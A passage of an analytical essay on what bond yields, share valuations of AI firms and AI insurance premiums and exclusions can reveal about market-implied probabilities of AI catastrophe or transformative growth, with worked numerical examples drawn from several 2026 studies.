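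Part of the problem is multiplying the average fall per release by the number of releases. The 0.098-point fall is a simple average over 30 windows of 60 daily changes each, or 1,800 daily changes. The period contains only about 800 trading days, so the total counts the average day more than twice. The total also assumes that each effect lasts and that no other AI news reversed it between releases. The first version of the study found a larger fall per release, 0.132 points, but a smaller total, 1.98 points, because it covered only 15 releases.

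### The ratio of two bond prices

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether a falling probability of extinction or abundance could explain the whole decline in yields. They used the ratio between the prices of two bonds that pay out on the same date. Like a credit spread, this ratio does not depend on the probability of either outcome.

Suppose two government bonds each make a single payment in 20 years. One pays a fixed number of dollars and the other pays an amount linked to inflation. If the chance of extinction before then falls from 10% to 8%, the chance of receiving a useful payment rises from 90% to 92%. Both prices rise by 0.92/0.90 − 1, or 2.2%. Both yields fall by about 11 basis points, which is similar to the decline that Andrews and Farboodi observed, but the ratio of the two prices does not change.

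Around AI releases, the price of ordinary bonds rose relative to that of inflation-linked bonds. The difference was marginally significant starting at a maturity of nine years and more significant at longer maturities. On this evidence, changes in the probability of extreme outcomes cannot have been the only reason yields fell. Investors may also have expected lower long-run inflation, perhaps because they thought AI would make goods cheaper to produce.

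The test rules out very little else. The probability of extinction may have fallen or risen while expected inflation changed, and the ratio would look the same. If the ratio had not moved, the probability could still have been constant.

Investors pay a premium for ordinary Treasury bonds because they are easy to sell and to use as collateral, and changes in this premium can also change the ratio. According to NBER's *US Treasury Bonds and Trade Policy Uncertainty*, the premium, called the convenience yield, is typically between 10 and 40 basis points, and economists measure it by comparing ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-linked ones. If it rose by five basis points, the price ratio for 20-year bonds would rise by about 1% without any change in expected inflation. An analyst would have to remove the premium before relying on the test.

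### Other reasons for yields to fall

The inversion above assumes that the whole economy behaves like one consumer and that government bonds are perfectly safe. Without those assumptions, good news about AI can lower yields even if investors expect more growth.

One possibility, as in Maresca's second model, is that AI moves wealth away from the workers who buy safe bonds. The gains may also go to wealthy people who save most of them, as in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026). The long-run interest rate in Caballero's model is

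*R* = *ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

where *ρ* is impatience, *W* is the owners' wealth and *θ* measures how strongly they want to accumulate it. Suppose that *ρ* is 4% and *θW* is 1, so the rate is 2%. If wealth then rises by 10%, the rate falls to 1.90%. That is about the same as the average decline per release in the forward rate.

A 10% increase in the wealth of capital owners should be visible in share prices, but Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much differently around releases than on placebo dates. This is weak evidence against both explanations, because share prices fluctuate so much that a gain of a few per cent could easily go unnoticed.

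The revised version of Caballero's model also fits the data less well than the earlier one. In the January 2026 version, Caballero emphasised that rising capitalist wealth lowers the return investors require. In the July 2026 revision, the interest rate falls only after the economy has accumulated enough AI capital, and until then the investment boom pushes it up. If AI releases made such a boom more likely, short-term real yields should rise, or at least fall less than long-term ones. Andrews and Farboodi instead found that real yields fell most at short maturities around the faster releases.

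Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, offer a different explanation, which is that AI makes government debt safer. When the economy grows faster, tax revenue rises but most spending does not. According to the Congressional Budget Office, a decade of productivity growth 0.1 percentage points slower than expected would reduce revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. Kung and colleagues calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points. (Further down, the same article puts the fall at 101 basis points.)

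They report that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. If yields fall by 70 basis points for each 0.1-point rise in expected growth, investors would have needed to raise their growth forecasts by only 0.013 points per release to produce that drop. Under the assumptions of Andrews and Farboodi, falling yields mean that growth forecasts fell. Two credible models therefore imply opposite changes in growth forecasts from the same fall in yields.

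Andrews and Farboodi looked for evidence of safer debt in credit default swaps on the US government. If investors had become less worried about a default, the price of this insurance should have fallen around AI releases. The price showed no unusual changes, apart from some movement several weeks before faster releases. Corporate bonds do not support the idea that government debt became safer either. If government bonds had become safer and company bonds had not, the gap between their yields should have widened on good news about AI, but it widened around the slower releases instead.

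The swaps rule out less than they seem to, because they pay if the government misses a payment but not if inflation erodes the value of its payments. Kung and colleagues expect better public finances to work mainly through lower inflation, a smaller term premium and a higher convenience yield, none of which requires a change in default risk. The swaps Andrews and Farboodi studied also cover only five years, while the budget gains build up over thirty. However, lower inflation cannot explain why yields on inflation-linked bonds fell.

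Christensen and Rudebusch use statistical models to separate the term premium from expected short-term rates. In the three-day windows, the real yield for the period from five to ten years ahead fell by about 63 basis points in total. They estimate that lower expected short-term rates accounted for 23 to 35 basis points of that decline, depending on the model. If the rest came from a falling term premium, an inversion that attributes the whole decline to growth or extinction overstates the change in beliefs by a factor of roughly two or three.

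None of this supports the common view that an investment boom raises interest rates, because that effect would have pushed yields up around good news.

### The opposite result for open-weight models

All the companies in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample keep their flagship models closed. Other companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, modify and run the models. Björkegren added open releases of this kind, including Meta's Llama and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral. The resulting list has 24 closed and 23 open releases.

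Closed and open releases had opposite effects. Fifteen trading days after a closed release, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points below its trend, and after an open release it was 11 to 15 points above. Yields on inflation-linked bonds changed less, falling 7 to 10 points relative to trend after closed releases and rising 7 to 9 after open ones. When Björkegren pooled all releases, the effect was roughly zero.

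The difference between open and closed releases is more reliable than the rise around open releases, which was indistinguishable from the ordinary trend in some tests. Björkegren also split the releases by performance, by distance from the best model of the day and by country of origin, and none of these mattered consistently. Trying several splits makes a chance finding more likely, but the p-value for the difference between open and closed releases was below 0.01, so it would stay below 0.05 even after correcting for five attempts.

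This result makes it hard to treat yields as a measure of AI's capabilities, since open and closed models use much the same technology. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who can use the technology. A closed model may concentrate profits in a few firms, while an open one may lead thousands of companies to borrow and invest in their own systems, which would raise interest rates. Investors might also believe that open models bring faster growth or, as some critics of open release have argued, a greater risk of catastrophe. All of these explanations predict a rise in yields, so yields alone cannot distinguish between them.

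### From a change to a probability

If the movements are real, investors consider AI important enough to revalue bonds that have no direct connection to it. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that markets may take transformative AI seriously. The trade-press article *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom* drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their early results, that bond investors seemed unconvinced. Both interpretations fit the data, because investors can only lower their estimate of an extreme outcome if they already considered it possible. A change of 0.049 points in expected growth only requires investors to believe that AI will affect the economy as a whole, not that it will cause extinction or growth of 30% a year.

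The same change in yields is consistent with very different starting probabilities. A fall in the annual hazard from 3% to 2.9% and a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% both lower the real rate by 0.1 percentage points. Subtracting the baseline removed the information needed to distinguish them.

If a falling hazard caused the entire decline, the hazard must have started at least as high as the size of that decline. This gives only a lower limit on the starting hazard, and the table shows how much the limit depends on the choice of releases and windows.

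| Source of the total | Fall in percentage points | Chance over 20 years at that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi, 30 closed releases, long windows | 2.93 | 45% |
| Christensen and Rudebusch, real yield five to ten years ahead, three-day windows | 0.63 | 12% |
| Christensen and Rudebusch, expected short-term rates only | 0.23–0.35 | 5–7% |
| Björkegren, open and closed releases together | about 0 | about 0% |

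Every row counts extinction and abundance together. Yields would have fallen by the same amount if investors had never worried about extinction but had gradually come to see unlimited abundance as less likely, so the lower limit for extinction alone is zero in all four rows.

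## Reading share prices and company valuations

A bond pays a fixed amount, but the dividends on a share depend on the company's profits, which AI could raise or destroy. Suppose that dividends grow at a steady rate *g*, that investors discount them at a rate *k*, and that the share has an annual probability *h* of becoming worthless. Then, approximately,

price / dividend = 1 / (*k* + *h* − *g*)

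In May 2026, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, cost about 94 times its yearly dividends, according to Wachter and Wachter. Its dividend yield was therefore 1/94, or 1.06%. With a discount rate of 8%, that yield fits either growth of 6.9% and no chance of ruin, or growth of 7.9% and a 1% chance of ruin each year.

The denominator is so small that the price is very sensitive to all three terms. If *h* rose permanently by one percentage point and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall from 94 to 49, but a one-point drop in expected growth would have the same effect. AI also changes the discount rate in both directions. Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured companies' exposure to AI from their conference-call transcripts and found that new opportunities lower the return investors demand from exposed companies, while uncertainty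 about regulation raises it.

Expected growth can even cancel out of the ratio. In one of Wachter and Wachter's models, a claim to everything the economy consumes costs 49.5 times current consumption whether AI has no effect or comes to dominate the economy, because the lower value of a dollar in a richer future exactly offsets the larger payments. Extinction risk would still lower the ratio but, as with bond yields, it has the same effect as impatience. One extra percentage point of either would reduce the ratio to about 33.

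### What AI companies' spending implies

Investment offers another way to estimate expected growth. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter put the total for 2026 at $755 billion. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the 2022 spending only replaced what wore out. Under these assumptions, the companies' AI capital in 2022 was worth 155/0.25, or $620 billion.

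Spending from 2024 to 2027 should come to $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times that amount. Suppose that AI became *B* times as productive just before 2024 and that companies want capital in proportion to productivity. They must then replace a year's wear on the old capital, expand it *B*-fold, and replace three years' wear on the larger stock:

0.25 + (*B* − 1) + 0.75*B* = 3.95

The solution implies that the companies are investing as if the AI sector had become about 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter concede that managers may be caught up in a bubble. Companies may also overinvest because each hopes to win a market that they cannot all win.

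Wachter and Wachter use share prices again to estimate the chance of further booms of this size after 2030. They add an equity premium of 5% to the 30-year real yield of 2.7%, which gives a discount rate of 7.7%. Subtracting the dividend yield of 1.06% leaves long-run growth of 6.6% a year. Since each boom adds 169% to productivity, the annual probability of a boom must be 6.6/169, or about 4%.

That result depends heavily on the assumed equity premium. A 4% premium lowers the probability from 4% to 3.3%. The calculation also attributes all dividend growth to AI. If two percentage points of that growth are ordinary growth, the original probability falls from 4% to 2.7%. Even a correct result would be the probability of a boom, not of harm, because total dividends can grow while most people become poorer.

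### AI shares as insurance

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, models AI shares as insurance for households that would lose income in a survivable singularity. A typical household buys public shares, while AI owners hold founders' stakes and other private capital that the household cannot buy. In the model, the singularity shifts consumption to these owners, and the household consumes 25% less.

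The price-dividend ratio of a share is

*P*/*D* = *A* / (1 − *A*)

with

*A* = *d* · [(1 − *p*) + *p* · (1 − *x*) · *m* · *G*]

Here *p* is the annual probability of a singularity and *x* is the probability that it causes extinction. *G* is the factor by which a survivable singularity multiplies the share's dividends. The number *d*, about 0.905, combines impatience with the effect of ordinary growth. Chen sets risk aversion at 4, so the risk weight *m* is 0.75^(−4), or about 3.16.

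AI companies pay 15% of all dividends before the first singularity and 32% after it. Total dividends also rise by 50%, so AI companies' dividends grow by a factor of 0.32/0.15 × 1.5, or 3.2, while other companies' dividends grow by a factor of only 1.2. Dividends from AI shares therefore rise most when the household needs money.

With a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no extinction risk, *A* for the other shares is 0.905 × (0.99 + 0.01 × 3.16 × 1.2), or 0.930, and their price is 13.3 times dividends. The same formula gives a ratio of about 76 for AI shares. This is much too high because the formula multiplies their dividends by 3.2 again at every later singularity, and AI companies cannot keep doubling their share of the economy. Chen's exact calculation gives 26.5, about twice the ratio for other shares. With a 0.5% annual chance, the ratio is 15.5 for AI shares, 1.4 times the 11.1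 for other shares.

AI agents wrote most of the paper, following Chen's outline and a set of automated tests. In the parts he wrote by hand, Chen lists the agents' errors and some of his own. The agents used invented data in early versions of the opening figure and missed relevant literature. A proposition about when households would block AI development is wrong as stated because Chen's instructions were flawed. The valuations above do not depend on that proposition, and readers can recalculate them from the model's equations.

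### Other explanations for the same premium

AI shares could trade at twice the valuation of other shares because a singularity has a 1% chance each year, or because a less likely singularity would hurt households more. An analyst therefore cannot infer the probability from the premium alone. The table keeps Chen's other assumptions, sets extinction risk to zero and varies how much the household loses.

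| Fall in household consumption | Risk weight | Annual probability if AI shares trade at 1.4 times others | Annual probability if they trade at twice others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.52 | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 3.16 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 40% | 7.72 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 16 | 0.1% | 0.2% |

A twofold premium is therefore consistent with roughly a 5% to 50% chance of a singularity within 30 years. Halving risk aversion from 4 to 2 lowers the premium only from 2.0 to 1.8 when the annual probability of a singularity is 1%, because a less risk-averse household also discounts ordinary growth less.

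The premium may come entirely from expected dividend growth rather than from demand for insurance. A price of 13.3 times dividends implies that the discount rate exceeds growth by 7.5 percentage points, and a price of 26.5 times dividends implies a gap of 3.8 points. Investors who expected AI companies' dividends to grow 3.7 points faster forever would pay the same premium even if they did not fear a singularity.

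Even the size of the actual premium is uncertain. *Hedging the Singularity* notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015. But part of that rise reflects higher earnings, and the S&P 500 contains many AI companies too.

The baseline also changes, because the premium depends on what households can buy. If they could buy all private AI capital, Chen's premium would largely disappear. Anthropic sold 980 million shares to the public in November 2026, which Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* describes as ordinary investors' first chance to bet directly on a stand-alone AI giant. This listing should have a modest effect, because Anthropic sold only about 5% of the company and much of the relevant capital will belong to companies that do not exist yet. But a series of such listings could shrink the premium even if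 the probability of a singularity stayed the same.

### Why a falling premium is ambiguous

Suppose the premium falls from 2.0 to 1.7. In Chen's model, this could mean that the annual probability of a singularity has dropped from 1% to 0.8%, which would be good news for a household that fears losing its income. It could also mean that the probability is still 1% but that a singularity now has a 20% chance of killing everyone. That would be a 0.2% annual risk of extinction, or about 6% over 30 years.

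The two cases look alike because the formula multiplies *p* by (1 − *x*), and 1% × 0.8 is 0.8%, so both leave the same chance of a singularity after which AI shares pay out. The valuations barely help to tell the cases apart. AI shares trade at 21.2 times dividends in the safer case and 20.5 times in the more dangerous one, while other shares trade at 12.3 and 12.0 times.

Extinction risk narrows the premium mainly because Chen assumes it replaces survivable singularities. If investors instead added a 0.2% annual risk of extinction and kept the chance of a survivable singularity at 1%, both kinds of share would lose value and the premium would fall only to about 1.97. A comparison between shares, like a credit spread, is therefore a poor way to detect extinction risk.

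### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic staff publicly warned about extinction from AI. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* reports that Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors cared about an AI apocalypse. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence thought the danger could increase AI sales, since companies and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves. If Singh is right, an AI company's shares could rise as the perceived risk increases, and the usual method of inferring lower risk from higher share prices would get the direction wrong.

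Other investors worried about losing money for reasons other than extinction. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, was far more worried about operational and security failures, citing CrowdStrike, a security company that lost much of its market value after releasing a faulty software update. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some people feared the government would respond to the warnings by taking a stake in Anthropic, which would dilute other shareholders.

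Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 8.3% in the five trading days after 4 September, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), in *"AI减速论"砸向芯片股* (2026). The last of those days, 14 September, accounted for 3.4 percentage points, so the shares had already fallen by about 5% during the week of the staff warnings. These interviews therefore do not show that prices held steady, but it is unclear whether the warnings caused that earlier fall.

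The drop on 14 September followed different news. Over the weekend, Amodei had called for slower AI development, and the heads of other AI companies had agreed. An index of chip makers fell by about 6% that morning, while Alphabet and Microsoft rose by almost 2%. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, cites an explanation from the analyst Gil Luria. If progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they have, but chip makers lose their customers' spending. (Prices were changing quickly. Meta was up in Roytburg's report but down in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*.)

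A real slowdown would presumably make a catastrophe less likely, so an analyst who interpreted the fall in chip shares as growing fear of catastrophe could have had it backwards. Oil prices, the ten-year Treasury yield and expectations of a Federal Reserve rate increase were also rising that day, which makes the fall even harder to interpret. Mint's *Chip stocks surge* reports that chip shares were recovering by 17 September.

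By a rough calculation, share prices should have fallen by nearly 10% if investors had gone from ignoring the risk of extinction to accepting Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade, with no danger afterwards. This is because most of a share's value comes from dividends more than ten years away. The Nasdaq fell 0.56% on 14 September, so investors evidently did not adopt such an estimate that day, unless good news offset its effect. They may already have held some estimate of the risk.

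A 10% fall in one company's shares would be weak evidence about the probability of AI harm. Nvidia lost 23% in a week in November, after its chief executive resigned and amid fears that AI shares were overvalued, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, INTC, MU, AMD Chip Stocks Rip Higher*.

### Harms that reach shareholders

Share prices can reflect harms that cost a company money, including outages, lawsuits, regulation and lost customers. To infer the probability of such a harm, the analyst divides the percentage fall in the share price by the fraction of the company's value that the harm would destroy. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Suppose fear of an incident lowers its share price by 5%. The implied probability of the incident is 29% if it would cost the company $300 billion, or 17% of its value, and 5% if it would bankrupt the company.

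Shareholders cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so damage beyond that point has no effect on the price. An incident that costs the world $2 trillion and one that costs it $20 trillion could both bankrupt Anthropic, and an analyst could not tell them apart from its share price.

Share prices may not reflect losses that companies do not have to pay for at all. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved disclosed to investors. The disclosures covered half of the incidents that the researchers could match to them, and covered failures of AI systems far more often than harms to society. Companies seemed to add missing risks only where someone could hold them to account. The researchers suggest linking incidents to share returns, which could show whether undisclosed incidents cost the companies anything.

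There is little evidence on how AI incidents affect share prices. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that, after allowing for general market movements, share prices fell by an average of 21% at the five companies it studied and by 0.13% across the financial industry. With so few companies, a single bad case could account for much of the 21% average. None of the five is an AI developer either, so it would be risky to use 21% as the loss given event for a company such as Anthropic.

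Investors also respond to AI that works well. In an exploratory analysis of 31 companies, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) found that share prices around news about AI agents in early 2026 fell most at companies whose revenue the agents most directly threatened. Shares that are most sensitive to AI news outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7% in the five days after major model releases, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). A fall in one company's shares after an AI announcement may therefore reflect fear of a competitor rather than of an accident.

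Analysts can use option prices to estimate the probability of a large fall in a share price. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a fixed price on a set date. Suppose a share costs $100, and one-year puts at $50 and $45 cost $1.20 and $0.95. Buying the first and selling the second costs 25 cents and pays $5 if the share ends the year below $45. Ignoring interest, the market-implied probability of that outcome is slightly under 0.25/5, or 5%, because a small part of the 25 cents pays for outcomes between $45 and $50. Most of that probability may have nothing to do with AI safety, since AI shares can also collapse because of weak sales, a scandal or a recession. The analyst still needs a baseline, such as the price of similar options on an equally volatile company that would not suffer from an AI incident.

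## Reading insurance premiums and exclusions

An insurance policy specifies the harm it covers, so its premium is the closest any market comes to pricing a particular AI failure. The price of an option on a company's shares also reflects the risk of weak sales or a recession, which an analyst would have to separate out. But a premium is not a probability, because insurers charge for more than the losses they expect.

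### What a premium pays for

A premium has four parts. The first is the expected loss, which is the probability of a claim times the average payout. The second covers expenses for brokers, staff and claims handling. The third compensates the insurer's investors for the risk of losing money in a bad year, and the fourth is profit.

Suppose a company pays $200,000 a year for $10 million of cover, and a covered event would use up either the whole $10 million or none of it. The premium is 2% of the cover, but 2% would be the annual probability only if the insurer charged nothing beyond the expected loss. The usual shortcut is to assume a multiple, meaning the premium divided by the expected loss. Then

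*p* = premium / (multiple × payout)

With a multiple of 3, the annual probability is 200,000 / (3 × 10,000,000), or 0.67%. With a multiple of 1.5, it is 1.33%.

The multiple combines two terms of the general equation, the baseline and the risk weight. At a multiple of three, a $200,000 premium implies an expected loss of $66,667. If $50,000 of the premium covers expenses and $20,000 is profit, those amounts belong in the baseline, and the remaining $63,333 is the charge for bearing risk. The risk weight is then (66,667 + 63,333) / 66,667, or 1.95.

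Few losses come in only one size, and the same premium implies more frequent claims if the average claim is small.

| Multiple | Average payout $10 million | Average payout $5 million | Average payout $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 1.33% | 2.7% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 1.3% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 0.40% | 0.8% | 4.0% |

AI insurance is too new for its claims to give a reliable ratio of premiums to losses, but cyber insurance, its closest relative, shows how much that ratio can vary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports loss ratios, the share of premiums that goes to claims, for the 20 largest US cyber insurers. In 2020, when ransomware attacks were common, the loss ratios of the best and worst quartiles differed by 74 percentage points. If the ratios were 25% and 99%, for example, premiums would be four times losses in the best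 quartile and would barely cover them in the worst.

Competition can also push a premium below the expected loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites earlier research in which insurers charged too little for a risk to win customers. A cheap policy from a company trying to establish itself in AI insurance is therefore poor evidence that the risk is small.

### Harm that never reaches the premium

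The premium for $10 million of cover is the same whether the event would cost the world $10 million or $10 billion. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, stand-alone AI policies offered limits of up to $50 million in mid-2026. The disasters they call societal-scale start at about $50 billion, a thousand times the highest limit.

Buyers have little reason to insure against more than they could lose, and a company's owners cannot lose more than their shares are worth. Lawyers call a company judgement-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might award. Weak demand for very large policies may therefore reflect companies' limited assets, or their hope of a government bailout, rather than a belief that large losses are unlikely.

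Liability insurance also pays only when the policyholder owes somebody money. If people suffer harm but have no legal claim, or cannot prove which system caused it, the insurer pays nothing and has no reason to include that harm in the premium.

The payout for a covered loss can also depend on the policy's wording. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, billions of dollars in insurance payouts depended on whether the destruction of the Twin Towers counted as one event or two. Suppose an AI system gives the same wrong answer to 1,000 customers, at a cost of $10,000 each, and the policyholder bears the first $50,000 of every loss. The insurer pays $9.95 million if the errors count as one loss, and nothing if they count as 1,000 separate losses. An analyst inferring a probability from the premium therefore needs the contract to know which payout to divide by.

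### AI cover and exclusions in 2026

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen of the 26 offered AI cover explicitly, six were older kinds of policy, and six were exclusions that insurers had filed or seemed likely to file. The comparison relies on insurers' public descriptions, regulatory filings and the trade press, because the contracts are rarely public. Leung and colleagues counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, so they regard their count of covered threats as an upper limit.

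AI insurance products cover different events. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold cover for models whose accuracy declines as real-world data drift away from the training data. Armilla, which sells through the Lloyd's market in London, emphasises hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. Coalition's cover concentrates on deepfakes and cyberattacks that use AI. Because the events differ, an average of the premiums would not estimate the probability of any one of them.

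Most AI risk is not priced separately. A law firm's ordinary liability policy might have to pay for a court filing with invented citations even though the policy never mentions AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Three of these researchers, including the lead author, work for a company that stands to gain from a market in explicit AI cover.

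Other insurers have responded by removing AI coverage from existing policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, filed forms that let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies starting in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own. US regulators have so far approved more than 80% of such forms.

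These exclusions are weak evidence about catastrophe. The standard form defines generative AI as any trained system that can create content, including text, images and code, so it removes cover for a copied photograph in an advertisement as well as for far worse harms. If fifty insurers adopt the form, their decisions are also not fifty independent judgements about the risk.

### Why an insurer may refuse an unlikely loss

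Insurance depends on customers' losses being largely independent. Take 1,000 companies that each buy the policy from the first example, with a 0.67% annual probability of a $10 million loss. The insurer collects $200 million in premiums and expects to pay about $67 million. If the losses are independent, it would face roughly 14 claims even in a 1-in-200 bad year, and the premiums would cover the $140 million in claims.

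Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same AI model and that the only danger is a fault in it. The probability for each company is still 0.67% and the expected loss is still $67 million. But the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once in 150 years, which is 50 years' worth of premiums. Regulators typically require enough capital to survive a one-in-200-year loss, so the insurer would have to hold about $10 billion. If its investors want a 5% annual return on that capital, they need $500 million a year, two and a half times the total premiums. The insurer would refuse the business even though the probability has not changed.

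The second case is closer to the actual market, in which three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same argument to the Financial Times. According to Leung and colleagues, he said insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but cannot readily price a model provider's mistake that affects many customers at once.

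Uncertainty about the probability can have the same effect. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a four-in-five chance that the annual probability is 0.1% and a one-in-five chance that it is 3%. The average is 0.68%, almost the same as before. But if 3% is right, the 1,000 policies produce about $300 million of claims a year against $200 million in premiums, and selling more policies increases the loss. Raising the price to cover that possibility drives away careful customers, who know they are being overcharged, and leaves the insurer with the careless ones.

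An exclusion is weak evidence that a harm is likely. Suppose insurers would exclude 90% of likely harms and 70% of unlikely harms that are correlated or poorly understood. An exclusion would then move even odds that the harm is likely only to 9 to 7.

Exclusions could become more informative if customers can pay to reverse them. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to buy back the cover that insurers have removed. If a policy with a $10 million limit costs $100,000 with the exclusion and $112,000 without it, the AI cover costs $12,000. For a loss of the full $10 million, that implies an annual probability of 0.04% if the premium is three times the expected loss, and 0.08% if it is one and a half times. Subtracting one price from the other removes the cost of insuring the customer's other risks, which makes up most of the full premium.

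### Incident counts and the use of AI

Insurers normally estimate probabilities from past claims per unit of exposure, such as accidents per mile driven. For AI, the number of incidents is uncertain and usage has grown enormously. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues built one index of incidents from news reports, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and another of usage from active users, messages, computing volume and business spending. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents rose to 3.8 times their starting level and usage rose to 19.3 times, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

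Expected incidents rose almost fourfold for a company whose use of AI grew as fast as the index, but fell by four-fifths for one whose use stayed the same. An analyst with only the incident count would wrongly conclude that AI had become almost four times as dangerous. A premium based on revenue or staff numbers would not reflect the difference between the two companies.

The 80% fall is a fragile result because it rests on three annual figures, and some series have no value for 2023. The rate still fell when the researchers left out any single series, and when they left out any two, with one exception. Without both news reports and lawsuits, only the companies' own disclosures remained, and the rate rose sharply, partly because of the missing data. For OpenAI alone, the rate fell by only an eighth from 2024 to 2025, because its measure of content reports and removals grew 5.1-fold while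 daily messages grew 5.8-fold. Company disclosures also include harm that the companies prevented, and they increase when a company searches harder for misuse.

A lower rate of incidents does not guarantee a lower expected loss, because the average claim may have grown. It would have to grow about fivefold to cancel the 80% decline. There are signs that claims are growing. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which cost the airline a discount. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it blamed for the loss of contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, and families were bringing wrongful-death cases against AI companies.

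The systems also change during the life of a policy. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that pace, agents can complete tasks eight times as long by the time a one-year policy comes up for renewal, so last year's claims came from a different product. Insuring 500 companies provides 500 policy-years of experience in a single year, but far fewer independent observations if most of them use the same few models.

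### Pricing from tests

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues propose that insurers test each system instead of waiting for claims. Their formula is

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the average cost of an incident. Insurers can often estimate it from the cost of similar human mistakes, such as bad financial advice, and use attacks by hired testers to estimate how bad the worst cases might be. The probability of an incident comes from trials under realistic working conditions, and exposure is the amount of use. Two more factors adjust for the system's design and the industry. The accumulation factor adds a charge for losses that could hit many customers at once.

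Suppose trials suggest two harmful errors per million tasks, a company runs five million tasks a year, and an average error costs $8,000. The company can expect 10 errors a year, for a loss of $80,000. An insurer might multiply this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for work in finance and 1.25 for accumulation, which gives $120,000. If 10% of the premium is profit, the premium is $133,333. An outsider who divided that premium by $8,000 would infer almost 17 errors a year instead of 10.

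Rare failures are hard to measure this way. A system that passes 10,000 trials without a harmful error could still have an error rate of three in 10,000, since a system with that rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. Over five million tasks, that rate would produce 1,500 errors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than two per million, testers would need about 1.5 million trials without an error. Trials are therefore most useful for estimating frequent, modest losses, and much less useful for the disasters that dominate public debate.

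### Pricing from scenarios

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and colleagues propose having insurance underwriters assess written disaster scenarios. In their example, a terrorist uses an AI system to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, then spreads it through twenty New York subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. An agency combines the underwriters' assessments, publishes them and commissions the next scenario.

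For each kind of disaster *k*, the underwriters supply an annual frequency *λ* and an average loss *ξ*. The expected annual loss is the sum

*λ*₁*ξ*₁ + *λ*₂*ξ*₂ + … + *λ*ₖ*ξ*ₖ

The table shows the calculation with invented numbers.

| Scenario | Annual frequency | Loss | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional power failure | 0.5% | $20 billion | $100 million |
| Chemical attack with AI help | 0.1% | $200 billion | $200 million |
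| Loss of control over AI that runs infrastructure | 0.02% | $2 trillion | $400 million |

The total is $700 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does not speculate systematically and may miss some scenarios. If the analyst has a 20% chance of noticing each scenario, the estimate will be $560 million too low on average.

More than half of the total comes from the scenario underwriters know least about. If they put its frequency at 0.002% instead of 0.02%, the total drops to $340 million. The model assumes that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, but no disaster has yet occurred to check them against. The US terrorism programme is also a weaker precedent for estimating frequencies than for estimating losses, because it mainly asks insurers what an attack would cost them.

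Keeping the scenario writers separate from the underwriters is sensible. Writers who also set the probabilities might be carried away by their own stories, while independent underwriters can give a vivid story a frequency close to zero. Carpenter and colleagues show that this improves the estimate if underwriters' errors about frequency shrink as the disaster gets larger. I doubt this condition holds for the largest disasters, which are least like anything underwriters have insured. The total across scenarios also leaves out disasters nobody has imagined, and it can count the same harm twice if the scenarios overlap.

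### Premiums charged by a government

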